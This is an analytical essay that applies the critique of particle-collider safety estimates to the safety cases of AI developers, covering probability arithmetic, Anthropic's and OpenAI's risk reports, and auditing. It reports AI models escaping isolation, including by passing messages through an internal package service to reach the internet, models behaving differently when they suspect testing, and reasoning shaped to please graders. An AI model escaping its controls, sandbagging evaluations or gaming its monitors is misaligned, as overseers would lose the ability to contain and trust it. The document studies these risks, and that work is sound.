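If the reasoning behind an estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the formula can raise the one-in-a-billion risk a millionfold but barely changes the 10% risk. Nobody would claim that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate for AI is 99.9% reliable, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, allowing for error turns the 10% estimate into a range of 5% to 55%, and even 5% is more than any collider safety limit would permit.

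The formula matters more for confident estimates, whether very low or very high. If there is a 5% chance that LeCun's reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, some fifty times his estimate. Ord and colleagues noted that such doubt also lowers extremely high estimates. Under the same assumptions, Yampolskiy's 99.9% falls to about 95%.

LeCun could reject the 10% risk assumed if his argument fails, since that figure is itself in dispute. If the risk in that case were one in a million, allowing for failure would not raise his estimate at all. The formula therefore cannot settle the disagreement. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate in which LeCun took part, asks whether the chance of extinction within 50 years is more like ">10%" or "1-in-a-gazillion". People disagree about the AI estimate itself, whereas both sides of the LHC dispute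 agreed that the calculated risk was tiny and argued about how far to trust the calculation.

A decision may not require a precise estimate of the risk. Bengio told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Anyone who agrees would reach the same verdict at 5% as at 20%, and would change it only if those estimates were several times too high. LeCun puts the risk at no more than 0.01%, about the same as the RHIC bound that reviewers at first called comfortable. That would still allow up to 800,000 expected deaths.

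### Why these estimates are not bounds

The risk figures for RHIC were upper limits, based on the survival of the Moon and the observed number of supernovae. No observation of that kind limits the risk from AI. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is a subjective estimate and sets no maximum. The true risk could be far above or below the experts' figures.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person or about the full automation of labour. Opinion also shifts quickly. The median date for human-level machines moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

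The estimates may be too high for several reasons. People who fear AI are more likely to join safety teams, attend events about the danger and volunteer a number. Ball complains that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air" and that hardly anyone asked how he reached it. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who gives such a number may mean little more than that they cannot rule out disaster. Commercial interest may also bias the estimates. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is, though Ball thinks many of those who give warnings sincerely believe them.

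The estimates could also be too low. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. If they have not considered the main arguments for danger, their low estimates deserve less weight. Experts may also overlook paths to catastrophe that nobody has described, much as the physicists of 1999 overlooked extra dimensions. People who build AI for a living also have an incentive to believe their work is safe.

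That last bias makes the warnings from inside AI companies hard to interpret. Critics of the collider discounted assurances that it was safe because they came from the people at CERN with most to gain from it. Senior researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, say that what the company is trying to build could kill everyone. Such a warning could bring regulation or drive away customers, so it would normally deserve extra weight as a statement against interest. If it also attracts investors, it deserves less weight, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

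Davila Montenegro suggests that credible forecasters should state their assumptions and which observations would change their forecast. This is a better test than their motives. Giddings and Mangano's argument about black holes met it, because a lack of old, massive white dwarfs would have refuted the argument. A bare figure does not meet it, whether the figure is 10% or 0.01%.

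## What the collider critique asks of AI safety claims

The possibility that an argument is wrong barely changes an estimate as high as 10% for the danger from AI in general. It matters more when a developer argues that a particular system is safe enough to train or release, because the claimed risk is then low and people act on the claim. AI companies have begun to publish such arguments. Ord and colleagues asked how likely the argument in CERN's report was to be wrong, and how likely a disaster would be if it was. Readers can ask the same questions about the AI companies' arguments.

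### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause a serious incident", into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. A reviewer can then attack a particular step instead of a general impression of safety.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings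 new complexity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current safeguards in three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and public release. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI concludes that several layers are safer than one, but does not estimate the probability that all of them fail.

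Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a full safety case. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Its main argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The fear is that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in ways that lead to a later disaster. The argument has eight parts:

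| What Anthropic assessed | Its judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have a strong ability to undermine oversight in secret | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment it already knows about | Low |
| A model has severe, unnoticed misalignment across all its behaviour | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent or limit a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment | Likely |
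| Safeguards would prevent or limit a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment across all behaviour | Somewhat likely |
| The list of ways a disaster could happen is good enough | Yes |
| Risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately | Low |

Anthropic released a newer model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, the company updated its August argument and again rated the misalignment risk as low, without giving a probability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating, but wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement that the data do not determine.

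Anthropic has changed its risk grade once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026 Anthropic raised the grade to low, citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Ord and colleagues thought a risk estimate should respond this way to doubt about the argument behind it, but CERN's two reports showed no such change in tone.

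A verbal grade still makes the claim hard to check. Take the two judgements about unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, so that safeguards fail 40% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe could then be as high as

0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%.

Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.1% and 80%, which gives 0.02%. The two readers would agree with every sentence in the table, but their estimates would differ by a factor of 20.

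### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer did give a number, and claimed in its safety case that the system has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone. This figure and those in the table are illustrative. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The table shows the overall risk once a reader allows for the possibility that the safety case is flawed.

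| Chance that the case is flawed | Disaster 1 in 1,000 if flawed | Disaster 1 in 100 if flawed | Disaster 1 in 10 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The claimed risk of one in a million accounts for much of the total only in the top left cell, where it makes up half. In the middle cell, the possibility of a flaw accounts for 99% of the risk, and expected deaths rise from 8,000 to about 800,000. If the developer did more research and reduced the claimed risk to one in a billion, the total risk in that cell would fall by only 1%.

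Which cell is realistic depends on the system. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems too low for at least one kind of argument, that a model is safe because it is isolated. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to isolate it, and on 20 September another reached the internet from a training environment. Developers can use small failures like these to check their estimates, as Ord and colleagues recommended.

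The chance of disaster if the case is flawed is harder to judge. Neither failure at OpenAI came close to killing everyone, so the chance is probably small for today's models, but it could be much higher for a system more capable than people. When a collider argument failed, physicists could still point out that a disaster required exotic and unobserved physics. A reader of a failed AI safety case has to rely on a general view of how dangerous such systems are, and many experts put that danger at several percent.

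A second argument can help a great deal. Suppose one argument is that tests show the model has no harmful aims, and a second is that isolation would contain it even if it did. Suppose also that each has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster is one in a million if either holds and one in 100 if both are flawed.

| How the arguments are related | Chance that both fail | Overall risk |
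|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Share a weakness with a 1 in 500 chance of defeating both | about 1 in 480 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Always fail together | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |

A second, independent argument cuts the overall risk by a factor of about 50. If there is even a one in 500 chance that a shared weakness makes both arguments fail, the reduction is slightly less than a factor of five, and almost all the remaining risk comes from that weakness.

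Anthropic's case has this kind of weakness. It treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that severe misalignment is rare, and it relies on monitoring to catch any that remains. Both arguments are much weaker if a model can evade oversight, so most of the other judgements in the case depend on the judgement that models probably cannot do this secretly.

The calculation also assumes that disaster is equally likely no matter how the first argument fails, which may be too optimistic for AI. A model capable enough to fool its testers may also be the most likely to escape isolation. If every disaster that the first argument fails to rule out is also one the second fails to rule out, the second argument provides no protection.

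### Theory, model and calculation

The three kinds of failure that Ord and colleagues distinguished also occur in AI safety cases. Here, their term "model" means a description of the system and its dangers, not the AI model itself.

**Theory.** Researchers have no settled theory of how training shapes an AI model's aims. In its August report, Anthropic argued partly from experience with earlier models, which assumes that new ones will resemble them. It acknowledged that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would undermine the case much as the 2001 papers on extra dimensions undermined the early assurances about black holes.

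**Model.** A safety case has to describe every route by which harm could occur, and OpenAI's July incident shows how one can be overlooked. The company's engineers had separated the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but let them fetch software through an internal package service. The agents passed messages to each other by writing files to this service, then reached the internet through it. As with the Castle Bravo bomb, the theory was sound but the description of the system omitted something important.

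A safety claim can rest on sound reasoning and still fail because of errors in calculation or implementation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several lapses at Anthropic, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. In another lapse, training exposed models' written reasoning to grading. That can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good grade, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Small slips like these are common in all technical work. Ord and colleagues cited audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and attributed the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to a leftover piece of code.

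Testing can uncover some of these failures, but AI models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently, which weakens the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how large this effect is.

A mistake in a paper about strangelets does not affect how strangelets behave, but an AI agent trying to complete a task may search for a gap in its restrictions, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. A flaw in an AI safety case is then more likely to lead to harm than if the agent could only come across it by chance. OpenAI has responded by having teams of its strongest models look for ways out of its training environments. This is a sensible test, but it can only reveal gaps that those models are able to find and willing to report.

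### Calculating the risk beforehand

Max Tegmark's "Compton constant", the chance of losing control of superintelligence, would replace verbal grades with a number. Companies that adopted the limit attributed to Arthur Compton, three in a million, would be accepting 24,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted part of the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, using four games and a rating system like the one in chess. When the stronger system led by 400 points, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three. These results are a reason to doubt one popular safety strategy. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from them, a developer would also have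 to know how well the games represent real supervision, how often a powerful system would try to cause harm, and whether other safeguards would stop it.

In the 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues considered numerical limits on risk more generally, such as a cap on how much a company's system may increase the chance of a cyberattack of a given size. They thought such limits had a clearer rationale than limits on what a system can do, but were harder to apply because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. They advised companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to set limits on capabilities, and base most decisions on those capability limits. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

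The main objection to demanding a number is that no sound method exists for producing one. A company under pressure to publish a figure could pick whatever assumptions gave an acceptable result, and the public might then trust that figure more than an honest rating of "low". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) partly supports this objection. In it, Stephen Barrett and colleagues worked through an argument that an AI system could not give much help to cybercriminals. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument by exposing its weak points.

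One reason for the difficulty is that confidence falls as an argument gets longer. If a case needs eight independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

Anthropic's eight judgements do not work quite like this, because some of them describe what would happen if others were wrong. Still, a reviewer who finds every step convincing should be less convinced by the whole argument.

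Barrett's result suggests asking for numbers without trusting them very far. A developer could publish a range for each important claim, along with the assumptions that affect it most. Readers could then see whether a low estimate of overall risk depends on an unsupported guess, as they could when Kent examined the RHIC bounds.

Developers can also set limits in advance on things they know how to measure. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test results would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next threshold for biological weapons. He also disputed the company's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A numerical limit makes clear what people are disagreeing about in a case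 near the threshold, even if it doesn't settle the disagreement.

### Who checks the safety case

AI companies have promised more outside scrutiny than CERN's safety reviews received. On 29 September 2026 six of them signed a White House accord on AI safety. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are due before the standards, which is an awkward order.

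The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and Faisal reports no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, much as CERN chose its own reviewers. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a company can ignore a finding it dislikes.

Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law signed in July 2026 made it the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty is harder for companies to drop than a promise, but the leading ones now release new models every few months, and OpenAI's two breaches happened within a single summer. An annual audit may therefore come too late to affect a decision about any particular model.

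Good audits also require agreement about what auditors should check and who is qualified to be one. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on the wider system of independent safety assessments. The Illinois audits could be mostly paperwork if such standards do not exist by 2028.

OpenAI has begun letting outside researchers work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, talking with employees and publishing results. Similar rules at CERN might have raised questions about Steven Giddings's visiting post.

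The few groups with the necessary skills now review several companies. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, investigated OpenAI's July breach and is one of the four groups inside OpenAI. Outsiders with this much experience can ask better questions than a judge could have asked about the LHC. But if METR's methods miss a problem at one company, they may miss it at the others too, so several favourable reports would be weaker evidence than they seem. The outside endorsements of CERN's conclusion had a similar weakness.

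Internal reviews can be useful too. One of the two internal reviewers of Anthropic's pilot report was Evan Hubinger, who has since warned publicly about extinction. He had less reason to want a reassuring answer than physicists waiting for their collider to start. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude's review may catch errors in reasoning, but it is poor evidence on the central question of whether Claude models can deceive their overseers.

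An auditor who took the collider critique seriously would do more than confirm that a company had followed its procedures. Ord and colleagues considered independent replication the most effective way to remove errors, so the auditor would repeat the important tests with different tools and staff. The auditor would also look for assumptions that several arguments share and try to refute the company's safety case, as Calogero's proposed red team would have tried to do with CERN's.

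### The price of asking for more

Stricter demands have a downside, which could be far larger for AI than for a collider. Postponing a powerful AI system might delay medical treatments, which would then come too late for the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. The table shows how many lives would be lost in a year's delay if AI could prevent various shares of those deaths, and how much the delay must reduce the chance of human extinction to save more lives than are lost.

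| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Deaths from a year's delay | Smallest worthwhile reduction in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10% | 6 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 30 million | 1 in 270 |

These figures count only people now alive. They show that excessive caution could kill people. If a developer really had reduced the risk to one in a million, eliminating the remaining risk would save only 8,000 expected lives, and a year's delay would be a mistake in all three rows. A limit like Kent's, which would only have been inconvenient for physics, could be very harmful if applied to AI.

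The same arithmetic favours delay when the risk is high. If the risk is 10%, a year of safety research that reduces it to 9% saves 80 million expected lives, more than the delay loses in any row. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. So the argument from lost lives depends on the risk already being low, which is what a safety case is supposed to establish.

The other objection is that a careful developer who slows down may let a careless one get ahead. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that a careful company would run a 2% risk of catastrophe by going ahead now and 1% after another year of work, while its rival would run a 5% risk. If the rival has a chance q of getting there first during that year, the risk from waiting is

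1% × (1 − q) + 5% × q

This is below 2% only if q is less than 25%. With a close rival, waiting could make everyone less safe.

The objection is valid, but every company can use it, because each can regard itself as the careful one. The company that raises it also supplies all the numbers and profits from the conclusion. A safety case checked by outsiders would at least show whether the company is more careful, as it claims.

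Competition has not made delay impossible either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. After the September breach, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has said that pausing puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

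Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass. OpenAI's separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for joint action by developers alongside government measures that change incentives and make compliance easier to monitor. Such rules would work only if careless rivals also followed them, which a voluntary accord cannot ensure.

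Some of the critique's requirements would take little extra time to meet. Before its largest training run, a developer can set its limits, list the ways its system might cause harm and invite outsiders to challenge its safety argument.
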